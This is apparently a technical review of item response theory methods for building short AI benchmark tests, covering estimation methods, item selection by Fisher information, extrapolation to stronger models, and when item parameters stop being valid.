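The improvement from 28% to 68% probably overstates how much the priors help with choosing items. A prior pulls the estimates from both halves toward the same value, so they agree more even if the prior doesn't help identify the best items. With an extremely narrow prior, every item would have the same discrimination in both halves, and retention would be 100%. A better test is whether the chosen items predict the results of models left out of the calibration. The 25-item tests of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, which used these priors, predicted those results better than random items did, though only slightly better on contextual harm.

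### Which estimation method?

In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) report the largest study of sample size and estimation method. They simulated response matrices under three common IRT models, using item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used language-model benchmarks. Because they knew the true parameters, they could check how well each of four estimation tools recovered them. They compared the tools on computing time, model rankings, predicted performance and item parameters across 18,000 simulation conditions.

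| Estimation method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal maximum likelihood | Averages over an assumed distribution of abilities, usually normal, and finds the item parameters that make the answers most likely | Can become infeasible on large benchmarks |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | Draws many random samples from the posterior distribution of all parameters | Can become infeasible on large benchmarks |
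| Variational inference | Approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution | Can give unreliable item parameters and rankings when models are few or their abilities are not normally distributed |
| Neural estimation | Trains one network to output abilities and another to output item parameters | Same as variational inference |

The tools that can handle a benchmark of 10,000 items work poorly when the set of models is small or unusual. Evaluators can instead cut the benchmark to a few hundred items before fitting, as metabench did, and use a classical method on the remaining items.

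Jiang and colleagues' results also mean that no single number of models is enough for every benchmark, because the distribution of the models' abilities matters as well as the number of models. Suppose the source models are twenty old ones with abilities near −2 and twenty new ones with abilities near 2. Many items with difficulties between −1 and 1 will split the two groups perfectly, even with 40 models. Twenty models spread evenly from −2 to 2 might be more useful for those items.

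Evaluators can run a small version of this simulation for their own benchmark. They generate artificial answers from the fitted parameters, with the same number of models and distribution of abilities as in their real data. They then fit the 2PL to these answers, choose the items with the highest information, and compare the estimated discriminations with the ones that generated the answers. If the chosen items' true discriminations are only half their estimates, the estimates from real data are probably at least as inflated, because real data also include related models and items that don't follow the 2PL.

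### Two studies with twelve models

Zhou and colleagues claim that items chosen by Fisher information can rank models better than the full benchmarks. Their method, PSN-IRT, is the neural one in the table, and it fits four parameters per item, including a guessing floor and a ceiling. They used the answers of 12 models to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks, so they had three answers for each item parameter.

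PSN-IRT predicted held-out answers correctly 80% of the time, compared with 71% to 72% for four older ways of fitting the same four-parameter model. The held-out answers came from the same twelve models, so this doesn't show how well it would predict a new model's answers. Zhou and colleagues also refitted the parameters on random subsets of the items, and the new discriminations correlated with the original ones at 0.74 to 0.82. But the refits used the same twelve models, and changing the models is more likely to change the parameters than changing the items.

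To compare the benchmark rankings with human preference, they combined the rankings from two public arenas where people vote on models' answers. When they left out the weak models, the rankings from all 41,871 items and from 1,000 random items each had a Kendall correlation of 0.24 with the human ranking. The correlation was 0.90 for the 1,000 items with the most Fisher information and 0.71 for the top 400.

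That difference is large, but correlations of exactly these sizes imply that the comparison included only seven models, which make 21 pairs. The full benchmarks ordered 13 of those pairs as people did, and the 1,000 chosen items ordered 20 that way. With the weak models included, the comparison apparently covered ten models, and the chosen items matched people's ordering on 38 of 45 pairs, compared with 37 for the full benchmarks.

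The result also concerns agreement with people, whereas most work on short tests tries to reproduce the full-benchmark ranking. If the chosen items agreed with people on 20 pairs and the full benchmarks did so on 13, the chosen items must have disagreed with the full benchmarks on at least seven. An evaluator who wanted to reproduce the full-benchmark ranking would count this as a failure. The chosen items may measure something people care about, but seven models are too few to tell.

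Choosing the 1,000 items with the highest discrimination worked much less well, with a correlation of 0.38. The strong models' scores on those items were practically identical. This is expected with eight strong models and four weak ones, because the items with the steepest curves split the two groups perfectly and don't distinguish one strong model from another.

*Laplace-PSN-IRT* examined the same neural method with 29,309 of the items. The calculated information was almost zero for 88% of items at the strongest model's ability and for 70% at the weakest model's. These calculations treat each estimated difficulty as exact. The study instead averages an item's information over the plausible values of its difficulty. For example, an item with a = 4 and b = 0 gives only 0.0001 units of information about a model with θ = 3, but if b is equally likely to be 0 or 2, the average is 0.14. Averaging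 reduced the share of items with almost no information to 6.5% for the strongest model and 9.3% for the weakest.

The study then tested whether the chosen items could reproduce the twelve models' ability ranking from the full item set. The table gives Kendall correlations when the short test is scored by ability. The figures for random selection come from two sets of 20 draws.

| Items | Information from point estimates | Information averaged over difficulty | Random items |
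|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.86–0.87 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.89–0.93 |
| 200 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| 400 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.97–0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.99–1.00 |

Random items did best at every length. When the tests were scored by accuracy, averaged information roughly matched random items at 400 items and was slightly worse at the other lengths. The study's explanation is that the full ranking comes from the same fitted model and item parameters, so any reasonable subset can recover it easily. That explains why the random items scored well, but not why the chosen items did poorly, since they had the same advantage. A more likely reason for the chosen items' poor results is that items chosen for one ability level give little information about models at other levels, and the twelve models' abilities ranged from −7.4 to 6.8. Choosing items for their total or worst-case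 precision over several abilities would reduce that problem.

Averaging also does not correct the main source of selection bias. The study held discrimination fixed at its estimated value because allowing both parameters to vary made the predicted probabilities much less accurate. An item whose discrimination is overestimated therefore still appears more informative than it is. With so few models, the rankings are also uncertain. Only two of the 66 pairs of models had a clear order at the 95% level.

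### Choosing a model, priors and held-out families

The choice between the 1PL and the 2PL depends on how much to trust the estimated discriminations. The 1PL is equivalent to using a prior on discrimination so narrow that every item gets the same value. It can't overrate an item's discrimination relative to the others, but it also ignores real differences. Stanford's HELM evaluation framework uses the 1PL for adaptive tests. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that on a benchmark of toxic comments, the 1PL's ability estimates had a correlation of 0.99 with average scores and gave the same ranking. When all models take the same items, the number of right answers determines the 1PL's ability estimate, so this agreement is expected whether or not the 1PL fits the data.

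With fewer than about 30 independent source models, the 1PL or a random sample seems safer than an unregularized 2PL. On SafetyBench, an adaptive test based on 19 source models was worse than random selection at most test lengths. With around 100 independent models, a 2PL with priors can probably identify many of the better items, though not their exact discriminations. Several hundred are needed before the calculated standard errors deserve much trust, and more if the hardest items matter. These thresholds are rough, and related models count for less than the same number of independent ones.

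Priors are advisable well beyond the smallest data sets. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) fitted a 2PL to only 24 models on its benchmark of proofs. It put normal priors on the abilities and item parameters, and estimated log a instead of a so that no discrimination could be negative. This made the fit more stable but, according to the study, didn't remove the shortage of data. Forcing discriminations to be positive also hides negative values, which are a useful sign of a wrong answer key. Items with negative discriminations should therefore be checked before the final fit.

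The width of the prior is best chosen using models left out of the calibration. For each candidate width, the evaluator estimates a held-out model's ability from half of its answers and calculates the likelihood of the other half. The predictions will be overconfident on items with inflated discriminations if the prior is too wide, and will miss real differences between items if it is too narrow.

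A random choice of held-out models makes the test too easy, because most will have close relatives among the source models. If a developer's 7-billion-parameter model is in the test group and its 8-billion-parameter successor is in the calibration, the item parameters already reflect many of the family's particular strengths. Holding out whole families avoids this:

1. Group all versions, sizes and fine-tuned copies of a model into one family, along with every agent that uses them.
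2. Set aside a few families.
3. Fit the item parameters, choose the prior and select the items using only the remaining families.
4. Compare the short test with the full results of the families set aside, and do the same for random tests of equal length.
5. Repeat with other families until each has had a turn.

The third step has to start from scratch each time. If the evaluator selects items once using all the models, the held-out families have already influenced the selection, and the test will look better than it is. The spread of errors between families is also a better guide to uncertainty than the spread between models, because fifteen families of ten models are closer to 15 independent checks than to 150.

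The evaluator can use the same held-out results to correct the stated precision. Suppose the short test has a stated standard error of 0.3, but its ability estimates for held-out models typically differ from their full-benchmark estimates by 0.45. The evaluator can then multiply the stated standard errors by 1.5, or make the test about 2.25 times as long to reach the original target of 0.3.

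## Do selected items still beat a random sample when the new model is stronger?

In most of the tests described so far, the source and target models had similar abilities. But evaluators often need a short test for a new model that may be better than every model they have tested. Researchers can simulate this with old data by calibrating on the weaker models of a leaderboard and treating the strongest ones as new. In two studies that did so, most of the methods that beat a random sample on similar models did worse than a random sample on stronger ones.

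### Eleven methods on 19 benchmarks

In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 ways of estimating a full-benchmark score from a few items. Their 19 benchmarks ranged in size from 277 sentence pairs to ImageNet's 50,000 images, and each had full results for 83 to 448 models.

In the first experiment, a random three quarters of the models were source models and the rest were targets. Each target answered 50 items. The baseline, accuracy on 50 random items, differed from the full score by 4.8 percentage points on average. The IRT-based estimator gp-IRT, which combines predicted results with a weighted average of the target's answers, reduced that error by 29.9%.

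A simpler method reduced it by 37.2%. This method draws 50 random items and fits a ridge regression that predicts a source model's full score from its results on those items. Ridge regression gives each item a weight and penalizes large weights, which keeps the fit stable when there are more items than source models. Drawing 10,000 random samples and keeping the one with the best cross-validated predictions raised the reduction only to 42.1%, so for similar models the prediction formula mattered much more than the choice of items.

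In the second experiment, the source models were the weakest half of each leaderboard and the targets were the top 30%. The table gives average errors in percentage points for seven of the methods.

| Method | Similar models, 50 items | Stronger targets, 50 items | Stronger targets, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random items, ridge regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
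| Best of 10,000 random samples, ridge regression | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Anchor Points, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| p-IRT | 3.5 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| gp-IRT | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The plain average doesn't use the source models, so its error hardly changed. Ridge regression's error rose almost fivefold, and the version with 10,000 samples did worse than the plain average on all 19 benchmarks. Of the other ten methods, only AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting) still beat the plain average overall, and it did so on 18 benchmarks.

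Ridge regression fails on stronger models partly because it pulls every estimate toward the average source model. In a simplified version with a single weight, suppose the source models' true scores average 40% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a score from 50 items has a standard error of 7 points. The best linear prediction is then 40 plus 0.67 times the amount by which the observed score exceeds 40. For models like the sources, this lowers the typical error from 7 points to 5.7. For a model whose true score is 80%, the prediction averages 67%, 13 points too low.

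In this simplified version, a longer test would reduce the bias, because the observed score becomes more reliable and the weight approaches 1. In the actual experiment, 200 items helped very little. One likely reason is that ridge regression gives zero weight to any item that every source model failed. A strong model may pass many such items, but those answers don't affect the estimate, however many the test includes.

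gp-IRT held up much better because part of its estimate comes from the target's real answers. It still gives its predictions too much weight, since it judges their bias on the source models. In the earlier example, an estimated bias of 3 points gave the predictions 37% of the weight. If the bias for a stronger model were 10 points, the same formula would give them only 5%, but the evaluator has no way of knowing this in advance. The problem grows with test length relative to the plain average. gp-IRT's error was 5% higher than that of random sampling at 50 items and 17% higher at 200.

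Zhang and colleagues also conclude that random sampling with twice as many items beats every other method, even on similar models. This holds for stronger targets, where doubling the random sample from 50 to 100 items reduced the error from 4.6 to 3.1 points, while AIPW with 50 items had an error of 4.0. It does not hold for the shorter tests on similar models, where in their averages 100 random items had an error of 3.3 points and 50 items with ridge regression had 2.9.

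### Error rises as models become less alike

A stronger model differs from the source models in its score, but it may also pass and fail different items. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues calculated how often a target and a source model get the same result on an item, compared with how often they would if their errors were unrelated:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

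Two models that each pass 80% of items would agree on 68% of them by chance, because both would pass 64% and both would fail 4%. If they actually agree on 84%, their similarity is 0.5. A target's similarity is its average over all the source models.

They then divided each estimation error by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the target's true score, and correlated the result with similarity. Without the division, models near 0% or 100% would look easy to predict because their scores vary less between samples. For almost every method except the plain average, less similar targets had larger errors. With random items and ridge regression, the correlation was below −0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks. Such a correlation is weak, but a much stronger one would be surprising because a single model's error on one test is mostly chance.

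Strength seems to matter more than family. The second study, *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026), held out each of five model families in turn, including Qwen and Llama. Its best method had a root mean squared error (RMSE) of 1.92 points on the held-out families and 1.90 in the ordinary test. The error of gp-IRT rose from 2.33 to 2.61. The source models still covered the whole range of scores, so they included models from other developers about as strong as most of the held-out ones.

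### A better method fails in the same way

Bowyer and colleagues tried to improve on existing short tests for models similar to the source models. They chose items with mRMR (minimum redundancy, maximum relevance), an older machine-learning algorithm. It uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. An item is relevant if its results are informative about the source models' full scores, and redundant if they are also informative about the results on items already chosen.

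The algorithm starts with the most relevant item and then repeatedly adds the one with the highest ratio of relevance to average redundancy. Suppose one candidate has a relevance of 0.30 and a redundancy of 0.20, and another has 0.24 and 0.08. The ratios are 1.5 and 3, so the algorithm picks the second candidate even though the first is more relevant.

For prediction, they use kernel ridge regression, which here gives weights to pairs of items as well as single items. This helps when passing both items in a pair indicates a higher score than the two separate results would suggest. They call the combination mRMR++.

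The next table shows their results on seven benchmarks from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Each test used 30 source models and 10% of the benchmark's items. In the extrapolation tests, the sources came from the bottom 70% or the bottom 50% of models, and the targets were always the top 30%. The last two columns give Kendall correlations between the estimated and true rankings.

| Method | RMSE, similar models | RMSE, sources from bottom 70% | RMSE, sources from bottom 50% | Ranking, similar models | Ranking, sources from bottom 50% |
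|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR++ | 1.93 | 8.58 | 11.36 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Best of 10,000 random samples, kernel ridge | 2.31 | 8.51 | 11.18 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| gp-IRT | 2.35 | 4.10 | 4.28 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Anchor Points | 4.88 | 10.11 | 11.69 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Random items, plain average | 3.54 | 3.84 | 3.82 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| AIPW | 3.02 | 3.52 | 3.57 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

mRMR++ was the most accurate method for similar models and one of the least accurate for stronger ones. Including somewhat better source models didn't rescue it. With sources from the bottom 70%, the targets began where the sources ended, and its error was still more than twice that of random items.

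The regression is probably the main cause of the error on stronger targets, because the two methods with kernel ridge regression had almost the same error there, although one chose its items by mRMR and the other from random samples. For mRMR++, the average absolute error with sources from the bottom half was 10.5 points, close to the RMSE of 11.4, which is consistent with the regression underestimating nearly every target by a similar amount. Bowyer and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem even in the ordinary tests, where mRMR++ scored the best models too low and the worst too high. They advise against using its subsets for models much better or worse than the sources.

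The bias differed enough between targets to change their ranking. A Kendall correlation of 0.51 means that about a quarter of the pairs of strong models were in the wrong order, compared with 12% for random items. The formula gives the most weight to items that distinguished weak models from one another, and those items evidently provide little information about which of two strong models is better.

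Choosing the wrong items can do similar damage even without regression. Anchor Points weights each chosen item by the size of the cluster it represents. If all 30 source models fail a fifth of the benchmark, those items look identical and can end up in one cluster, so that a single item determines 20% of a strong model's score. This may also explain why Anchor Points did much worse here than in the study by Zhang and colleagues, which used more than 200 source models on the same leaderboard, so fewer items would have looked identical.

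### How AIPW corrects a random sample

AIPW starts with accuracy on a random sample and adjusts it if the sample seems easier or harder than the rest of the benchmark. For a benchmark of N items, it works as follows:

1. Draw n items at random and run the target model on them.
2. Fit a ridge regression that predicts the target's result on an item from the source models' results on the same item. Each tested item is one data point.
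3. Use the regression to predict the target's result on every item, including the ones it took.
4. Subtract the average prediction for the tested items from the average prediction for the untested ones.
5. Multiply this difference by 1 − n/N and add it to the target's accuracy on the sample.

Suppose a model takes 100 of 1,000 items and passes 80%. The regression predicts an average of 80% for the tested items and 75% for the untested ones, so the tested items appear to be 5 points easier than the rest. The estimate for all 1,000 items is 80 + 0.9 × (75 − 80), or 75.5%.

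Now suppose the regression's predictions are 15 points too low on every item, so it predicts 65% for the tested items and 60% for the others. The prediction for the others is still 5 points below the prediction for the tested items, so AIPW still gives 75.5%. An estimator that counts the actual answers on the tested items and fills in predictions for the rest, as p-IRT does, would give (80 + 540)/1,000, or 62%.

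The regression could also be wrong about which items are hard for the target. Because the tested items are a random sample, such mistakes affect both averages about equally, so the adjustment adds little bias, though it does add some noise. If the source models' results are unrelated to the target's, the ridge penalty shrinks the weights, the predictions become nearly constant, and the estimate falls back to roughly the sample accuracy. Some error remains in small samples because the regression is fitted to the same items that it then corrects, but this error goes to zero as the sample grows.

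The other regression in these studies lacks this safeguard. It learns one formula from the source models and applies it to every target, whereas AIPW fits a new regression to each target's own answers.

AIPW's advantage depends on how well its predictions match the target's actual results. When the sample is a small part of the benchmark, the adjustment can remove at most a fraction r² of the variance, where r is the correlation between predicted and actual results. A correlation of 0.7 would reduce the typical error by up to 29%, and a correlation of 0.5 by up to 13%. At 50 items, Zhang and colleagues measured reductions close to these, 30.4% for similar models and 12.6% for stronger ones. At 200 items, the reduction for stronger models was only 2.3%. Several of their benchmarks have fewer than 600 items, so a sample of 200 leaves much less error to correct.

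AIPW can help more on a large benchmark. On ImageNet, AIPW with 50 images per model had a lower average error than plain accuracy on 100 random images, but the 100 random images gave more accurate estimates for the target models least like the source models. In tests by Bowyer and colleagues, AIPW led random sampling on stronger targets, but the confidence intervals overlapped, so the lead could be due to chance.

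AIPW can't just be added to a subset chosen by Fisher information. The correction works because the tested items are a random sample, so the regression's errors are about the same on them as on the other items and mostly cancel in the subtraction. Items chosen by Fisher information differ systematically from the rest. Weighting can correct for unequal chances of selection by counting items more if they were less likely to be drawn, which is the "inverse propensity" in the method's name. But it can't correct for taking only the k most informative items, because the other items then have no chance of selection.

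### Can a random sample be improved safely?

The random baseline in these studies is an average over many draws (100 in Zhang and colleagues). An evaluator who builds a fixed random subset uses only one draw, which may be a bad one. Because AI models tend to fail the same items, a sample that is too easy for one model is usually too easy for the others.

In *Random Is Almost Enough?*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) derive the size of this shared error. Suppose the models pass about 70% of a 1,000-item benchmark, and the results of any two models correlate at 0.3 across items. A random 50-item subset then typically shifts the average score of a large group of models by about 3.5 points, and one subset in twenty shifts it by about 7 points or more. Testing more models doesn't reduce this error, because they are all tested on the same items. The error has little effect on rankings, but it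 matters when comparing a subset score with a published result on the full benchmark.

Their remedy, BestRand, draws a random pool of items four times as large as the planned test and runs five cheap models on it. It then draws 128 random subsets from the pool and keeps the one where the five models' scores are closest to their scores on the whole pool. Each target model's estimated score is its plain accuracy on that subset.

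One experiment used low-scoring source models and high-scoring targets, and another used older sources and newer targets. The table gives average errors in percentage points.

| Method | Weak to strong | Old to new |
|---|---|---|
| BestRand | 1.74 | 1.73 |
| Random items, plain average | 2.02 | 2.01 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 2.46 | 2.27 |
| Anchor Points | 5.63 | 8.23 |

BestRand's error was about 14% lower than that of random sampling in both cases. The gain is small, but it shows that selected items can still beat a random sample on stronger models if the selection only rules out unbalanced samples. The cheap models' results affect only which subset the evaluator uses, not the score formula, so at worst the subset is roughly as good as an ordinary random sample.

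The losses of tinyBenchmarks are weaker evidence about extrapolation than they seem, because the main experiments in this study used only five source models, far too few to fit item parameters well. Even in ordinary tests on text benchmarks, with a fifth of the items, tinyBenchmarks had an error of 2.26 points, compared with 2.11 for random sampling. Much of its disadvantage therefore existed before the targets became stronger.

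### Do newer source models help?

If weak source models are the problem, calibrating on more recent models should help. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, tested a version of this idea with whole benchmarks instead of items. They collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, including 2026 frontier models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Their system, BenchPress, predicts a model's missing scores from its known ones, using two factors to describe how models differ.

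They split the models into thirds by release date. They trained BenchPress on either the oldest or the middle third, then used it to predict each newest-third model's remaining scores from three revealed ones. Predictions were better after training on the middle third (p = 0.002). The experiment doesn't show how much better they would be if the training models were as new as the models being predicted, because BenchPress never trained on the newest third.

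It also doesn't separate strength from other differences between old and new models. Developers report results for new models on different benchmarks than they did for old ones, so the middle third probably shared more benchmarks with the newest models. The other findings do fit the item-level studies. Removing models whose scores closely tracked the target's made predictions worse, while removing all other models from the same developer had no clear effect.

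In another test, they predicted the scores of 27 newly released models using only models released earlier. The median error was 9.2 points with one score revealed per model, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. These figures exaggerate the improvement because the error measure counts each revealed score as a prediction with no error. If a model has 25 scores and ten are revealed, the median is the third smallest of the 15 errors on the hidden scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also note that BenchPress is not designed to predict a much stronger model from weaker ones alone.

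### The missing test of Fisher information

None of these four studies tested a subset chosen by Fisher information on models stronger than its source models, and a search found no other study that did. Bowyer and colleagues describe metabench, which selects items this way, but leave it out of their extrapolation results. Including it would still have been a poor test, because there were only 30 source models. The closest evidence comes from the adaptive test ATLAS, which estimated ability on ARC less accurately when the target models were newer than the source models. This evidence is indirect because newer models aren't always stronger.

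The results for gp-IRT and p-IRT suggest that item parameters fitted to weak models remain somewhat useful for stronger ones, since both methods degraded far less than ridge regression. But this evidence is only indirect, because neither method chooses items by information, and the studies measured errors in the full score, while a Fisher-selected test mainly aims to estimate ability.

This calculation assumes that the item parameters are exactly right. It uses the earlier example benchmark, in which every item has a discrimination of 1.5 and the difficulties are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Suppose an evaluator chooses only items with difficulty 0, which are the most informative about the average source model. The table compares the information from one of these items with the average for a random item.

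| Ability of the target | Chosen item (b = 0) | Random item, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

For a model of average ability, the chosen items are about twice as informative as random ones. The advantage disappears at an ability of roughly 1.5, and at 3 a random item gives more than four times as much information as a chosen one, because a random sample includes some hard items. This is an extreme case. Greedy selection over all the source models would also pick some harder items for the best of them, so the advantage would last to a higher ability. Errors in the item parameters would probably make it disappear at a lower one.

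The published tests also involve smaller jumps in ability than evaluators face with frontier systems in 2026. Their targets were the better models on leaderboards from 2024 or earlier, most of them open models. A larger jump should make the regression methods fail more badly. It could also make random sampling look better, because the standard error of a plain average shrinks near the top of a benchmark. With 50 items, it is 6.5 points for a model that passes 70% and 2.4 points for one that passes 97%. In the second case, AIPW would have only one or two failures to fit its regression on, so its correction would probably help little.

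## When do difficulty and discrimination estimated on past models stop being valid?

A short test for a stronger model relies on item parameters estimated from weaker models. In IRT's 2PL, a model's chance of passing an item depends only on its ability and the item's discrimination (a) and difficulty (b). If the 2PL is true, weak and strong models should therefore yield the same item parameters, apart from estimation error and the choice of scale. Psychometricians call this parameter invariance.

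An item's pass rate depends on the ability of the models tested, even when its difficulty and discrimination stay the same. For example, an item with discrimination a = 1.5 and difficulty b = 2 has a pass rate of 5% among models with ability 0 and 50% among models with ability 2.

The scale matters because each calibration usually gives its own source models a mean ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose newer models have a mean ability of 2 on the old scale, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If an item has a = 1.5 and b = 2 on the old scale, calibrating on the newer models alone would give it a = 0.75 and b = 0, though the item is unchanged. Invariance therefore requires only that the new difficulties, plotted against the old ones, lie on a straight line and that all discriminations change by the same factor.

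Comparing an item's parameters estimated on old models with those estimated on new ones is least likely to detect a change when the new models are much stronger, which is when evaluators most need the check. Suppose 100 old models have abilities around 0 and 100 new ones have abilities around 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. Items with difficulty near 0 are too easy for the new models and items with difficulty near 4 are too hard for the old ones, so the comparison depends on the items in between. For an item with difficulty 2 and discrimination 1.5, each group's estimate of the discrimination has a standard error of 0.47, so the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of 0.66. The discrimination would have to fall from 1.5 to about 0.2 before the change was statistically significant.

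Chosen items also tend to look worse in a new calibration, even if they haven't changed, because selection favors items whose information was overestimated. The split-half experiment by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues showed this effect.

Parameters estimated on past models can be inadequate for testing a new model in four ways. The items may be too easy for the new model, or the hardest items may never have received usable parameters. Some items may become easier or harder relative to the rest. A strong model's few remaining failures may also come from errors in the answer key.

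### Items that have become too easy

When a model's ability θ is well above an item's difficulty b, its chance of failing is about exp(−a(θ − b)), where a is the item's discrimination. Each further unit of ability then divides the item's information by roughly e^a, which is 2.7 for a = 1, 4.5 for a = 1.5 and 20 for a = 3. The table gives the number of identical items a test would need for a standard error of 0.3.

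| Ability above difficulty | a = 1 | a = 1.5 | a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 20 | 5 |
| 1 | 57 | 34 | 28 |
| 2 | 106 | 110 | 500 |
| 4 | 630 | 2,000 | 200,000 |

When a model's ability matches an item's difficulty, an item with discrimination a = 3 gives nine times as much information as one with a = 1. This advantage is gone once the model's ability is 1.3 units above the difficulty, and at 2 units above, the a = 3 item gives only about a fifth as much information as the other. Choosing the most informative items for older models therefore favors those that lose information fastest as models improve.

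For a model D units above an item's difficulty, the most informative discrimination is about 2.4/D, which is 1.2 at 2 units and 0.6 at 4. The easy items in a benchmark that are most useful for a much stronger model are therefore ones that an information rule would probably have rejected. They are still much less useful than harder items, since a test would need about 400 of them for a model 4 units above their difficulty.

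In this situation the 2PL can be exactly right. The situation is recognizable because the new model passes almost every item, as the old parameters predict. On 20 items with a = 1.5 and b = 0, a model with ability 2 gets a perfect score 38% of the time, and a model with ability 4 does so 95% of the time.

The calculated standard error can understate how far off the estimate is. After a perfect score on those 20 items, the MAP estimate is 1.82 and its standard error, including the prior, is 0.53. If the model's true ability is 4, the estimate is off by about four standard errors. The standard error is too small because the formula evaluates information at the estimated ability, where the items still look fairly informative.

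A low average score doesn't guarantee that a benchmark has informative items for the best models. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson fitted a 2PL to the answers of 29 models on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of expert-level academic questions. On average, the models answered 17% of the 428 fitted items correctly. But the items were most informative at an ability of −0.35, below their median difficulty of 0.41, and information fell sharply above 0, where the strongest models were.

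The reason seems to be that the hardest items discriminated least. Engineering questions had the highest median difficulty (1.65) and the lowest median discrimination (0.77), while computer science questions had a median difficulty of about 0.10 and a median discrimination of 2.63. This is a small student project, and some discriminations hit the software's upper limit of 5. With 29 models, very steep curves arise most easily where many models have similar abilities, so the peak may partly reflect the abilities of the source models. The 2PL also does not account for guessing, and blind guessing would score about 17% on questions with six options.

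### Items too hard to calibrate

An item that every source model fails has no finite difficulty estimate, so evaluators usually drop it. This matters more for stronger target models, which need harder items. Suppose there are 100 independent source models whose abilities follow a standard normal distribution, and every item has discrimination a = 1.5. All 100 models would fail an item of difficulty b = 3 about 5% of the time, one of b = 4 about half the time, and one of b = 5 about 85% of the time. A target model with ability 4 would need items around b = 4, and about half of those would have been dropped.

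Keeping items that every past model failed doesn't help much, because the data give only a lower limit on their difficulty, and any finite estimate comes mainly from the prior. A hundred failures are nearly as likely with b = 5 as with b = 50, but a model with ability 4 would pass the b = 5 item 18% of the time and the b = 50 item almost never.

Sharma and colleagues started with 513 HLE items and removed 85 that all 29 models had failed. If an evaluator calibrated on the remaining items and counted the 85 as failures when estimating full scores, even a model that could pass every item would get an estimated score of at most 83%. Leaving the 85 out of the score avoids that ceiling but measures performance on an easier benchmark. An evaluator can recognize this problem when many items were dropped and the new model passes some of them.

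ARC-AGI-3 shows how quickly the problem can become serious. It is a set of interactive puzzle games with no instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules and the goal. When it launched in March 2026, humans could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1%. If an evaluator had calibrated the benchmark then, treating each level as an item, they would have had to drop nearly all the levels.

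Scores rose within months, but they depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the games. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own harness, with retained reasoning and compression | 38.3% |
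| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider adapter | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard harness | 70.3% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider adapter | 100% |

The July score comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and the September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the perfect score. By September, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Within about six months, models could solve levels that none could pass in March, and a March calibration would have contained almost no information about those levels.

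People could solve the ARC-AGI-3 levels that every model failed, so those levels were valid tests. On other benchmarks, an item that every model fails may have a wrong answer key. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, examined 20,986 items from seven benchmarks and found 27 on which every generative model disagreed with the key. They inspected these items and judged that 22 had the wrong answer marked as correct and the other five had no clearly better answer.

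Pass/fail results can't separate the two cases, but the wrong answers that models chose offer a clue. If each of 29 models had even a 10% chance of guessing an HLE item correctly, independently of the others, all 29 would fail only 5% of the items. They actually all failed 17%. Many models probably chose the same wrong options, either because those options are tempting or because some are actually correct. HLE's creators kept only questions that models of the time couldn't reliably answer. This filter favors questions with tempting wrong options or faulty answer keys, as well as difficult ones.

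### Items whose relative difficulty changes

Invariance breaks when two models of equal ability have different chances of passing an item for some other reason, such as one having seen the item before. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning. It makes the old parameters invalid only when items shift by different amounts. If a new training method made every item easier by one unit, the old parameters would remain valid and the new models would have abilities one unit higher. For the same reason, no analysis of the response matrix can distinguish contamination that makes every item equally easier from a real improvement.

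Uneven contamination can severely distort a short test. Suppose a model has ability 0 and the test has 20 items with a = 1.5 and b = 2. The model would normally pass about one. If it has memorized the answers to five of them, it will pass about six, and its estimated ability will rise from 0 to 1.4. *Potential Impact of Item Parameter Drift Due to Practice and Curriculum Change* (Han and Guo, 2011) lists security breaches, practice and curriculum changes as causes of drift in human exams. Benchmark items that leak into training data are the counterpart of a security breach.

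Tools and reasoning at test time also change difficulty more for some items than for others. A long multiplication and an obscure fact might both have b = 2 for models that answer immediately. A calculator makes the multiplication trivial but leaves the fact as hard as before. Similarly, a model that reasons for several minutes should gain more on a long derivation than on a recall question.

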